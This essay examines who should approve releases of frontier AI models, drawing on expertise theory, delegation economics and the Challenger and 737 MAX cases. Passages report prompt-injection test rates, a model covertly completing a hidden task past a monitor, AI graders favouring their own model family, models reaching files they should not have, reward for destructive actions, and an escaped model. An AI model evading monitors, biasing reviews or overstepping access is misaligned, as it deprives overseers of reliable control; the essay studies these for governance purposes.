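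An approver would also have to know whether the safeguards will hold. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one set of coding tests, 9.26 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.68 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. But Fable 5.1 had not answered most of the requests itself. Of those that received a valid response, a filter for cyber misuse had diverted 95 percent to another older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The misuse filter had weakened the protection against prompt injection, and only somebody who knew how the system routes requests could have worked that out from the score.

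An approver must also ask whether the evidence is complete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have exposed the gap, because the filters worked but were not running on those platforms. Finding it required knowledge of the company's systems and the habit of asking what a report leaves out.

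The last question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk at the CB-1 level as low but not negligible. Whether that is low enough is a value judgement that knowledge of virology cannot settle.

No single job covers all six questions, and the biological part alone requires more than one profession. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped build all the virology tests described above, has a team for the biological part. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes its staff as spanning virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy.

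### What four people could judge unaided

The table gives a rough estimate of what four people could each judge about the biological risk of Mythos 5.1 without help from colleagues.

| Question | Machine-learning researcher | Biologist | Lawyer | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Mostly | Partly, by using it | No | No |
| Do the tests measure it? | Partly: scoring, effort, leaked answers | Partly: likeness to real laboratory work | No | No |
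| How would harm occur? | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Partly | Only which requests they should block | No | No |
| Is the evidence complete? | Partly | Partly | Partly: against the company's published promises | Partly: can order staff to look |
| Is the residual risk acceptable? | No special standing | No special standing | Only whether the law allows it | Has the mandate, but needs the other answers |

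The researcher and the biologist need each other's knowledge, perhaps more than either realises. A biologist who gets a poor answer from the model may conclude that it lacks the information, when it has learned to refuse. A researcher can recognise a refusal but may overrate a fluent laboratory plan in which a dose is wrong by a factor of ten. Anthropic's reviewers found errors of that size in the model's plans.

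A lawyer is used to interpreting words such as "significantly help", which the CB-1 threshold depends on, but the difficulty here is establishing the facts to which those words apply. The lawyer is most useful for checking completeness, because Anthropic's policy and the law both specify things that the company must assess and publish. The chief executive knows what a delay would cost and can commit the company's money. Many chief executives of AI companies also have technical training that helps them judge, but the training doesn't come with the position, and their successors may not have it.

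### Doing, questioning and checking

Nobody could do expert work in all these fields, so an approver would have to meet a lower standard. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe one in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), which they call interactional expertise. Unlike people with contributory expertise, who can do the work of a field, people with interactional expertise have only learned its language well enough to discuss the work with practitioners, follow their disagreements and ask good questions. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in a small blind test, physicists in the field could not reliably tell his written answers from a colleague's.

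Many approvers have the more modest ability to check that staff followed a procedure. For the virology tests, a contributory expert could design a better test. An interactional expert could ask how the score would change if the model had more time, and notice an evasive answer. A procedural checker could confirm that the tests took place before the release and that the right person signed the report.

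Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 offer some evidence on how much the ability to question helps. Experts and non-experts worked with the model on weapons scenarios, and it tended to present optimistic plans and play down obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The parallel is loose because an approver questions colleagues rather than a model, but a confident presentation by a safety team poses much the same problem for an approver who doesn't know what to challenge.

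In a second exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. But specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the language model had not mentioned. With only five teams, the result is tentative, but it suggests that an approver with a broad scientific education and good tools could do surprisingly well and would still miss the kind of detail that can make a safety case fail.

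A reasonable standard would therefore be interactional expertise in the fields that matter most to the decision, with specialists on hand for the rest. Procedural checking still has some value, since a checklist of every route into the model could have exposed the unfiltered traffic. But someone with deeper knowledge has to write the list, and a checker will not notice a risk that the list's author forgot.

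### Choosing between experts who disagree

On some questions an approver will remain a novice, and sometimes the experts will disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust. Since the layperson cannot settle the question itself, Goldman, a philosopher, looked for indirect evidence and identified five sources:

- the arguments that the experts offer;
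- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of their competence by third parties, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

We can try these out on a dispute from the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A board member with no technical training might have to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

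The approver could follow some of the arguments. The survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent. It takes no expertise to see that this answer is compatible with a 40 percent chance. She would find it harder to assess METR's objection that AI could speed up research dramatically long before it replaced researchers. For such cases, Goldman suggests watching how well each side answers the other. When METR updated its review, it dropped two criticisms because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. One was that the report said no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one participant had never directly answered the question. This counts in METR's favour, but judging by such exchanges can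 also favour the side that is better at debating.

Agreement among experts is easy to misread. Goldman warns that more experts add weight only if their opinions are at least partly independent, so 16 colleagues using the same model at the same company count for less than 16 independent opinions. Five of them had initially given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Both organisations thought the risk was very low, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it, and a board member who only counted opinions would miss that disagreement.

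Credentials help the board member less than they would in medicine, because no licensing body certifies people to assess AI risk. METR's experience is directly relevant to the survey, since it has run randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It lacks expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the board member knows only because METR acknowledges it. She should therefore trust METR more on the survey than on Anthropic's assumption that AI research will be automated before those fields.

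An outsider deciding whom to trust can most easily look at each party's interests. Anthropic benefits if people accept its report. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, although it removed nothing. METR therefore had some reason to be gentle, which makes its criticism of the report more credible. But a board member who distrusted everyone with an interest could rely only on people who had never seen the internal evidence, because the developer decides who gets access.

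Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson who cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether it arrives on time. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR relied on the fact that the model had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. No approver could have known this on the day of release. For rare catastrophes, a good outcome is also weak evidence that the decision was good, since a model with a 2 percent chance of disaster will usually look as safe afterwards as one with a 0.01 percent chance. Companies could build a more useful record from smaller predictions, such as how long a new filter will withstand attacks by outside testers.

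The cues helped most with the parts of the dispute that concerned ordinary reasoning and incentives, and least with the technical parts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, goes further and argues that novices should stop trying to solve such disputes. An approver cannot just suspend judgement, because withholding consent stops the work. But the company can decide in advance what happens if doubt remains, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for alarms. If serious disagreement always led to stronger safeguards, the approver would only have to recognise the disagreement, without working out who was right.

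### How far specialists can judge

Replacing the novice with a specialist would not remove the uncertainty either. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says a decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. The company also treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may reveal more later.

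This approach works well while models fail the tests, but a pass does little to show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic reached that point in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It introduced stronger protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The same difficulty now arises in tests of expert-level ability. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field. Anthropic still decided that the model was below CB-2, because it considers such tests necessary but not sufficient and gave considerable weight to the opinions of people who had worked with the model.

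Those people did not always agree. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer, which supports Anthropic's decision. But the panel had only three chemists, so replacing one could have changed the overall impression considerably. The reviewers also criticised the model for weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, and Anthropic suspects these faults were worse in the version they used than in the finished model. It says this modestly reduces its confidence.

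Outside evaluators cannot always supply the knowledge an approver lacks. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that its work was not meant to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. An approver who saw METR's name in the report might wrongly assume that it had independently checked the company's decision.

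Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of AI risk management into three groups: those where science has not reached a consensus, those where AI practice clashes with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A more knowledgeable approver would help most with the third group, for instance by noticing that three raters are too few. Appointing a specialist won't settle questions on which science has no consensus, but a specialist can better judge how uncertain the answer is. A company should be suspicious of even a well-qualified approver who never finds a case too close to call.

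### When AI systems produce the evidence

AI systems now produce and filter much of what an approver reads. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1's alignment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts reviewed hundreds by hand. Claude models did much of the remaining reading, screened training runs, and monitored how staff used the model.

An approver would also have to know how often the AI reviewer misses something. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found no long-running deception by Mythos 5.1. In separate tests, the model evaded a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 while carrying out a hidden task in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and in 13.9 percent with it. Testers had optimised their prompts to get the best performance from the model, so these figures don't describe its ordinary behaviour. But an approver needs them to judge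 how strong the evidence is when a monitor finds nothing.

AI reviewers can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded a transcript slightly more generously when testers told it that the transcript was Claude's work, a bias Anthropic had not seen in its models since Claude Opus 4.7. Goldman's warning about independence applies here too, because several reviewers from one family of models may share the same blind spots. Some of the problems Anthropic describes came to light in other ways. Outside evaluators, not the company's own tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models reached systems or files they should not have. During training, people reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks were rewarding destructive actions, in a setting where AI classifiers often could not tell whether the model was cheating.

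AI review can still help an approver, especially in checking whether a report is complete. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment assessment left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two observations related to an incident during outside testing. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe them and considered both less worrying than the incident it had reported. No board member could have read that many discussions before a release, but she would still have had to decide whether to accept Anthropic's explanation.

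The same tools could help a chief executive or board member understand the technical evidence. A model can explain a virology score in plain language and answer questions about it. But Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 built on the user's framing and rarely questioned it, so it answered weak questions poorly. If an approver asked it why a release was safe, it would probably give a good explanation without questioning whether the release was safe.

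## The case for giving authority to those who know

AI developers mostly give the final say on a model to executives, who can rarely judge all the evidence themselves. One remedy would be to move the right to approve to the people who can. The argument for doing so is short:

- Good sign-off decisions depend on relevant knowledge.
- Some of that knowledge is costly to pass from one person to another.
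- An approver who lacks it must either guess or defer to someone who has it.
- So the right to approve should sit with the people who have the knowledge.

Judging the size of a risk takes knowledge. An approver without it may make the right decision by luck, but that is no reason to give her sign-off authority. Experts have no special standing to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so this argument supports giving them authority over at most the technical part of a sign-off.

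An approver can do more than guess or defer to the experts. They can learn enough to question the experts, pay for a second opinion, or withhold consent until somebody produces better evidence. These options all take time, so the premise that an approver must either guess or defer is most convincing when a decision is urgent.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the people who know want roughly the right things. A researcher who fully understands a training run but is eager to start it might be a worse approver than a cautious colleague who understands half of it. Economists have studied this tradeoff between knowledge and aims for decades, mostly in ordinary business decisions.

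### What it costs to move knowledge

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) classifies knowledge by how hard it is to transfer. It ranges from general knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, which anyone can pass on easily, to specific knowledge, such as an operator's feel for the quirks of one machine. Scientific knowledge also counts as specific, however widely it applies, because it is so hard to transfer.

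They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it. Students who own a physics textbook still pay thousands of dollars for help learning the subject. Similarly, a director who has received a system card doesn't yet know what its writers know.

A company can bring knowledge and decisions together by moving the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or by moving that right to whoever has the knowledge. Moving the knowledge is harder than it often looks after a mistake, when people find that the decisive fact would have fitted into one sentence. Jensen and Meckling point out that sending this sentence in time requires knowing beforehand that it will be decisive. Otherwise, someone has to send it along with many other facts, most of which the recipient will never use, and the effort of moving the knowledge includes sending them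 all.

For example, someone judging the prompt-injection score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would first have had to pick out the diverted requests, from everything in the system card, as the detail that changed what the score meant.

If everyone in a company wanted the same thing, it could give each decision right to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Since they don't, Jensen and Meckling weigh two costs. The first is the cost of poor information, which includes the expense of gathering knowledge and the losses from deciding without it. It falls as a decision right moves down the hierarchy from the chief executive's office, and it is lowest at the level that has the relevant knowledge. The second is the agency cost of giving a decision to people with their own aims. The company has to supervise and reward them, and it still loses something when they pursue those aims. Jensen and Meckling assume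 that agency costs are zero in the chief executive's office and rise ever faster further down. The best place for the right is the level at which moving it one more step down would add as much in agency costs as it saved in information costs.

On Jensen and Meckling's own assumptions, authority should move down towards the people with the relevant knowledge but stop somewhat above them. By the time it reaches their level, information costs have stopped falling while agency costs are still rising.

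The assumption that agency costs are zero at the top is doubtful for AI safety, because it holds only if the chief executive's aims are the ones that matter. When a model could harm outsiders, the public's aims matter too, and a chief executive who profits from an early launch does not fully share them. An evaluator whose job is to find dangers may share them more closely, so moving sign-off authority from the executive to the evaluator could reduce both information and agency costs. Moving it to the team that wants to launch would save information costs but might make the conflict of aims worse. The case for expert authority is therefore much stronger for some experts than for others who know just as much.

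What people want also depends on how the company measures and rewards them. Brickley, Smith and Zimmerman (2020), in *The Economics of Organizational Architecture*, use cases such as the collapse of Barings bank to argue that a company must match its performance measures and rewards to the decision rights it gives people. An evaluator with sign-off authority whose bonus depends on the launch date would be a poor safeguard.

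The best place for a decision right can also change. Decisions are better made at the top when tools carry specific knowledge up the hierarchy, and lower down when tools make head office's knowledge available there. Jensen and Meckling also expect regulation to move decisions upwards, because the headquarters staff who deal with the regulator acquire knowledge that nobody else in the company has. Laws such as California's SB 53 may have this effect on AI developers, whether or not their executives understand the models any better.

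### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It uses a simple mathematical model to show how an executive can have formal authority but little real authority.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical at first, and some are so bad that neither would choose a project blindly. Both can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior becomes fully informed with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Anyone who doesn't become fully informed learns nothing.

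The superior's best project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well their aims agree. If α is 1, he always recommends what she would have chosen. If it is 0.6, she gets on average 60 percent of the value she could have had.

Suppose first that she keeps formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own best project. If only he is informed, she accepts his suggestion, because it is worth something to her and she has nothing better. This is rubber-stamping, and in these cases he has the real authority. With effort fixed and its cost left out, keeping authority is worth:

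EB + (1 − E)eαB

If she delegates, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed. If only she is informed, he follows her suggestion. Delegating is therefore worth:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

For example, with B = 1 and α = 0.6, a chief executive might be able to judge one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), while her research team can judge eight in ten (e = 0.8).

| Who is informed | Probability | Value to her if she keeps authority | Value to her if she delegates |
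|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.08 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only the superior | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the subordinate | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.532 | 0.500 |

Keeping authority is slightly better, at 0.532 against 0.500. The entire difference comes from the first row, because formal authority matters only when both people are informed and want different things. In general the difference is Ee(1 − α)B, which here is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.032. It is zero when the superior knows nothing, because she then accepts whatever the subordinate proposes.

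This undermines part of the simple argument. A superior's ignorance makes her formal authority useless to her, but not harmful. As long as she knows she is ignorant and defers, the company loses nothing by leaving that authority with her, and the more she knows, the more the company gains from her having it.

Suppose that in the 10 percent of cases where the superior feels informed, she is wrong and the project she insists on is worth nothing. Keeping authority then yields only 0.432, while delegating to the subordinate yields 0.48. An approver who can't judge the evidence is therefore more dangerous when she thinks she can than when she defers to her subordinate.

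A figurehead with sign-off authority is still a problem if others believe she is checking the work. Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions under which superiors tend to become figureheads. In their model, a superior gains less from investigating when her subordinate works harder or when she trusts him more, so she checks less. A diligent and well-meaning safety team can therefore make an executive less attentive.

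Overload has the same effect, because a superior with many decisions to make can spend less effort on each. Aghion and Tirole show that a company does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because this makes their promise not to interfere believable. That may be good for a company that wants new products, but in a safety sign-off, an overloaded superior can let a bad proposal through.

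Urgency also encourages rubber-stamping. When a product has a short useful life, each day of checking reduces its value, so the superior settles for a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without a formal model, that a subordinate whose aims differ from hers may therefore submit his proposal late. A clever superior would treat the lateness as a warning and check more carefully. An AI company could likewise give extra scrutiny to any safety report that arrives the night before a launch.

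### What delegation does to effort

So far, E and e have been fixed, and the superior has had no reason to delegate. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation is that it changes how hard people work to become informed.

The subordinate's favourite project is worth b to him, and the superior's favourite is worth, on average, only a fraction β of that. If she has formal authority, his effort to learn is wasted whenever she is informed too, because she will overrule him, so his reward for a little more effort is (1 − E)b. Under delegation she cannot overrule him, and her knowledge helps him only when he has none of his own. His reward for a little more effort rises to (1 − βE)b, and he works harder. The superior works less, because she can no longer use what she learns to overrule him, and her reward for a little more effort falls from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B.

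In the example, delegation would have to raise the subordinate's chance of being informed from 0.80 to just over 0.86 to make up for the superior's loss of control. If delegation also led her to stop investigating, his chance would have to reach about 0.89. Neither figure includes the value of the time she saves, which favours delegation a little more. So when the superior knows little, keeping authority has only a small advantage, and a modest improvement in the experts' work would outweigh it.

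Evaluators would plausibly respond like this, because a team that expects the chief executive to launch regardless of its findings has little reason to spend another month looking for a flaw. Aghion and Tirole cite business history as evidence for the general effect, including the reorganisations of Du Pont and General Motors, though they acknowledge that only more thorough studies could confirm it. But evaluators may work hard under either arrangement for other reasons, such as professional pride or fear of the model.

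Delegation can also encourage subordinates to share what they know. A subordinate who helps his superior understand the projects makes it easier for her to overrule him. In the model, he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e, that is, if he would get more from her informed choice than from keeping control himself. If β is also 0.6 in the example, he does better to keep quiet. Once he has formal authority, he can explain everything without the risk of being overruled. A research team might likewise be most open about its training run with a reviewer who has no power to stop it. The company would have to decide whether better information was worth giving up the reviewer's power to stop the run.

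### Where the model fits safety approval badly

Aghion and Tirole had ordinary projects in mind. In their basic model, the subordinate's preferred project never causes the superior a loss, though it may be less profitable for her than her own preferred project. Safety sign-off exists because some proposals could do enormous harm, and that risk changes what an uninformed approver should do.

If nine proposals in ten are worth 1 and the tenth does damage of 20, approving all of them has an average value of −1.1 per proposal. An approver who knows nothing would do better to refuse everything, for a value of zero. She would do better still if she could make proposers prove that their projects were not harmful. If the proof were always reliable, she could approve the nine good proposals and reject the other, for an average of 0.9.

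In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole explain that formal authority can be valuable even to an uninformed superior, because she can use it to force her subordinate to inform her. If one of the possible projects would hurt her, she can withhold approval until he discloses evidence that his proposal is not that one. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can serve the same purpose in AI development.

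But this works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify without effort once she has it. Soft information amounts to a recommendation she must take on trust. Much of the evidence about AI models lies in between, because an approver can check that a test took place but may be unable to tell whether it measured the right thing. She therefore needs to know enough to recognise proof when she is given it, but she doesn't need to be able to produce it herself.

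The risk of severe harm also weakens the case for full delegation. Aghion and Tirole themselves mention that full delegation may be a mistake if the subordinate could sometimes impose very bad decisions. In another footnote, they consider a project that the subordinate knows he would like but that would hurt the superior. Under delegation, he may investigate less because he can fall back on that project. They would rule out the project in advance if both sides knew what it was worth, and otherwise give the superior a veto in certain circumstances. A developer could similarly let its research leads approve most training runs but reserve approval of any run above a capability threshold for someone else.

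The model also includes payoffs only for the two people in it and leaves out harm to outsiders. A proposal with a high α might serve the executive very well because others bear the risk. Close agreement between a chief executive and a research team does not protect outsiders if both want to launch too early.

Approvers usually know something, and both they and the experts can be wrong, so it is also unrealistic to divide people into those with full knowledge and those with none. OpenAI's staff were partly informed when the company underestimated what its escaped model could do.

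Finally, the argument about effort concerns initiative, the search for good projects that the superior cannot specify beforehand. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where everyone already knows what counts as misconduct, as with fraud or tax evasion, and more checking makes people behave better. A sign-off involves both. Looking for an unknown danger in a model takes initiative, which delegation may encourage. But if the rule is that every training run must have a monitor, the company should check that people follow it, since compliance takes no initiative.

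### The evening before the Challenger launch

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a useful test of these ideas because sworn testimony shows who knew what, and when. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets had failed in the cold (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006, *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*).

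Most of the testimony is in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had inspected the boosters and found jet-black grease between the two O-rings of a joint, a sign that hot gas had got past the first. He thought cold rubber would be slow to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

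The engineers presented their data that evening in a teleconference with NASA managers at the Kennedy and Marshall space centres. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. NASA's people objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do it with.

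Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, was "appalled" by that advice, but he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Deference was working up to this point, since Kilminster had accepted his engineers' judgement and Hardy had accepted Thiokol's. The launch would have been postponed.

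Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and his colleague Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad. Both gave up when they realised they were not getting through. In an account on the Online Ethics Center website, Boisjoly recalls that Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked quietly whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund was one of the four company officials who overruled the staff engineers (UPI, 1986).

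When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Thiokol now considered the temperature data inconclusive. The managers had agreed that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

The people with formal authority over the launch were not on the call. Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, never heard that Thiokol had objected. Stanley Reinartz, the manager of the shuttle projects office at Marshall, told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

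Moore and Aldrich were uninformed superiors in Aghion and Tirole's sense. They approved what reached them, while the Marshall and Thiokol managers below them held real authority over the question of the seals. Those managers held it because they controlled what their superiors were told, not because they understood the joint better than Boisjoly did.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, which supports the premise that good decisions need knowledge. But what Moore most needed to know was that the engineers who worked on the joint didn't want to launch. That is general knowledge by Jensen and Meckling's definition, because it is easy to pass on, and Moore could have acted on it without understanding O-rings. An expert's conclusion is usually easy to communicate even when the reasons behind it are very hard to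 explain. A single telephone call would probably have saved the shuttle without changing who had the authority to make each decision.

Boisjoly's reasons were specific knowledge of the kind that is hardest to pass on. They came from hardware he had seen himself, and he couldn't turn them into the numbers that NASA wanted. He failed to persuade even people at the same table. If he and Thompson had held the right to approve the launch, they wouldn't have had to persuade anyone, and Challenger would have stayed on the ground that morning. This is the best evidence for giving authority to those who know.

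### The engineer who changed his mind

Lund's part in the decision complicates that lesson. He was Thiokol's head of engineering and had presented the recommendation not to launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, had asked that afternoon for Lund to take part because he wanted an engineering decision rather than a management one. A rule that the head of engineering must approve every launch would have given the decision to Lund, who approved this one.

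Lund explained that the burden of proof had changed without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The managers looked for proof that the motor would fail and found none.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, pointed out that even the accident did not prove that the seals would fail. Five of them held, so anyone who had claimed that they would all fail would have been wrong. No amount of knowledge would have let the engineers provide such proof, but requiring proof that the seals would work at 26°F would have kept the shuttle on the ground. The rule about who has to prove what may therefore matter as much as who gives approval. In an AI company, a knowledgeable safety lead who could delay a release only by proving that the model was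 dangerous would be in Lund's position.

Accounts of the reversal differ. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer, which is a conflict of aims in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Lund said he had been genuinely confused about what he had to prove. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Pressure and confusion could easily have worked together, since a manager who feels that a customer wants a different answer is less likely to ask why the burden of proof has moved.

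Lund was not the only expert on the side of launching. Hardy came from Marshall's engineering directorate, and during the break he discussed the data with several of his main advisers, none of whom disagreed with his reading. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials told the commission the engineers' data "didn't hold together". The claim was partly fair, because Boisjoly's evidence for an effect of temperature was thin. Since there were experts on both sides, NASA could not have settled the dispute by giving the decision to those who know without first choosing which engineers that meant. The best answer is those who had worked most closely on the joint, but it is easier to give after the accident.

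### What the engineers had already accepted

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a gradual decline in judgement among both managers and engineers, and rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. She calls this decline the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people come to accept a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

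The space shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When one first did, the people responsible tested it, thought they understood the cause, and flew again. Several flights later it happened again, and the joint still held. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says those responsible "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Each flight that came back seemed to show that the previous decision had been sound. In a passage that Times Higher Education quotes, she says the "managers and engineers working most closely" on the problem believed the joints were an acceptable risk.

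These people knew the boosters better than anyone else, and this may have made the erosion easier to accept. They had measured it, explained it and calculated a margin for it. Vaughan adds in a later chapter, *System Effects*, that every shuttle mission produced anomalies in many parts, so one more did not look like a sign of danger. She gives a similar account of the loss of Columbia in 2003.

Boisjoly's testimony fits her account. One chart he presented that evening gave the reasons for continuing to fly with the known fault. Tests had shown that the second O-ring could keep contact with the metal during the first fraction of a second after ignition, and he called this his "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions. He objected to this launch because the cold was outside the range of experience on which that comfort depended.

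Some of the Thiokol engineers testing the joint in 1985 had become increasingly worried and frustrated. In July of that year, after a joint's first O-ring had failed to seal and its second had eroded, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The booster project manager at Marshall then waived it for six flights in a row, and Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Engineers with sign-off authority might have insisted on a slower flight schedule or an earlier redesign.

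A veto for Boisjoly and Thompson would very probably have stopped the Challenger launch on January 28, but it is doubtful that it would have stopped the earlier flights, because the engineers who understood the fault best had found reasons to accept it at the time.

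## Why knowledge alone does not qualify an approver

An approver can understand a danger thoroughly and still misjudge it, as the engineers who knew the shuttle's O-rings best did when they came to accept their erosion. Other reasons to withhold authority apply even to experts whose technical judgement is sound. The people who know a model best often built it and gain from its release. Deciding that a risk is worth bearing is partly a value judgement, and technical skill gives no special standing to make value judgements. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm are also outside the company and have never agreed to the risk.

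Each of these objections has a good reply. Aircraft makers and NASA have struggled with the same problems for decades, and their experience helps us judge how much of each objection still holds.

### Experts with something to gain

A researcher who has spent a year on a model has several reasons to want it released. Her shares in the company may rise, a successful launch helps her career, and she would like people to use what she made. These interests can bias her judgment even if she is honest, especially when the evidence supports more than one conclusion, as much of the evidence about frontier models does. She would find it hard to explain away a model that breaks out of its sandbox, but she could much more easily persuade herself that an expert panel's mixed ratings indicate a low risk.

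William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than their supervisors. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that people who have worked long and hard on a system, including on its safety, cannot be relied on to examine critically what might go wrong, because it is hard to believe in the work and doubt it at the same time. An engineer who has worked on a misuse filter for six months may therefore be the wrong person to decide whether it is good enough, even if her pay doesn't depend on the launch.

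The best objection to excluding the builders is that they would still influence the decision. An approver who has no stake in the release but can't judge it herself must rely on what the builders tell her, so their interests still affect the decision and are harder to see. Builders also have a lot to lose from a disaster. It may be better to give sign-off authority to experts who did not build the model and whose pay and promotion don't depend on its release. This only works if the company can protect experts whom it also employs.

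### The engineers who certified the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a hard test of that condition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets its safety rules, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, and the law allows it to delegate much of the work. For decades the FAA chose individual engineers at the manufacturers to act on its behalf. From 2009, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing ran its own unit to do this work and selected the members. These "authorized representatives" approved Boeing's designs for the FAA, but they were paid by Boeing and reported to its managers.

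The 737 MAX contained new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

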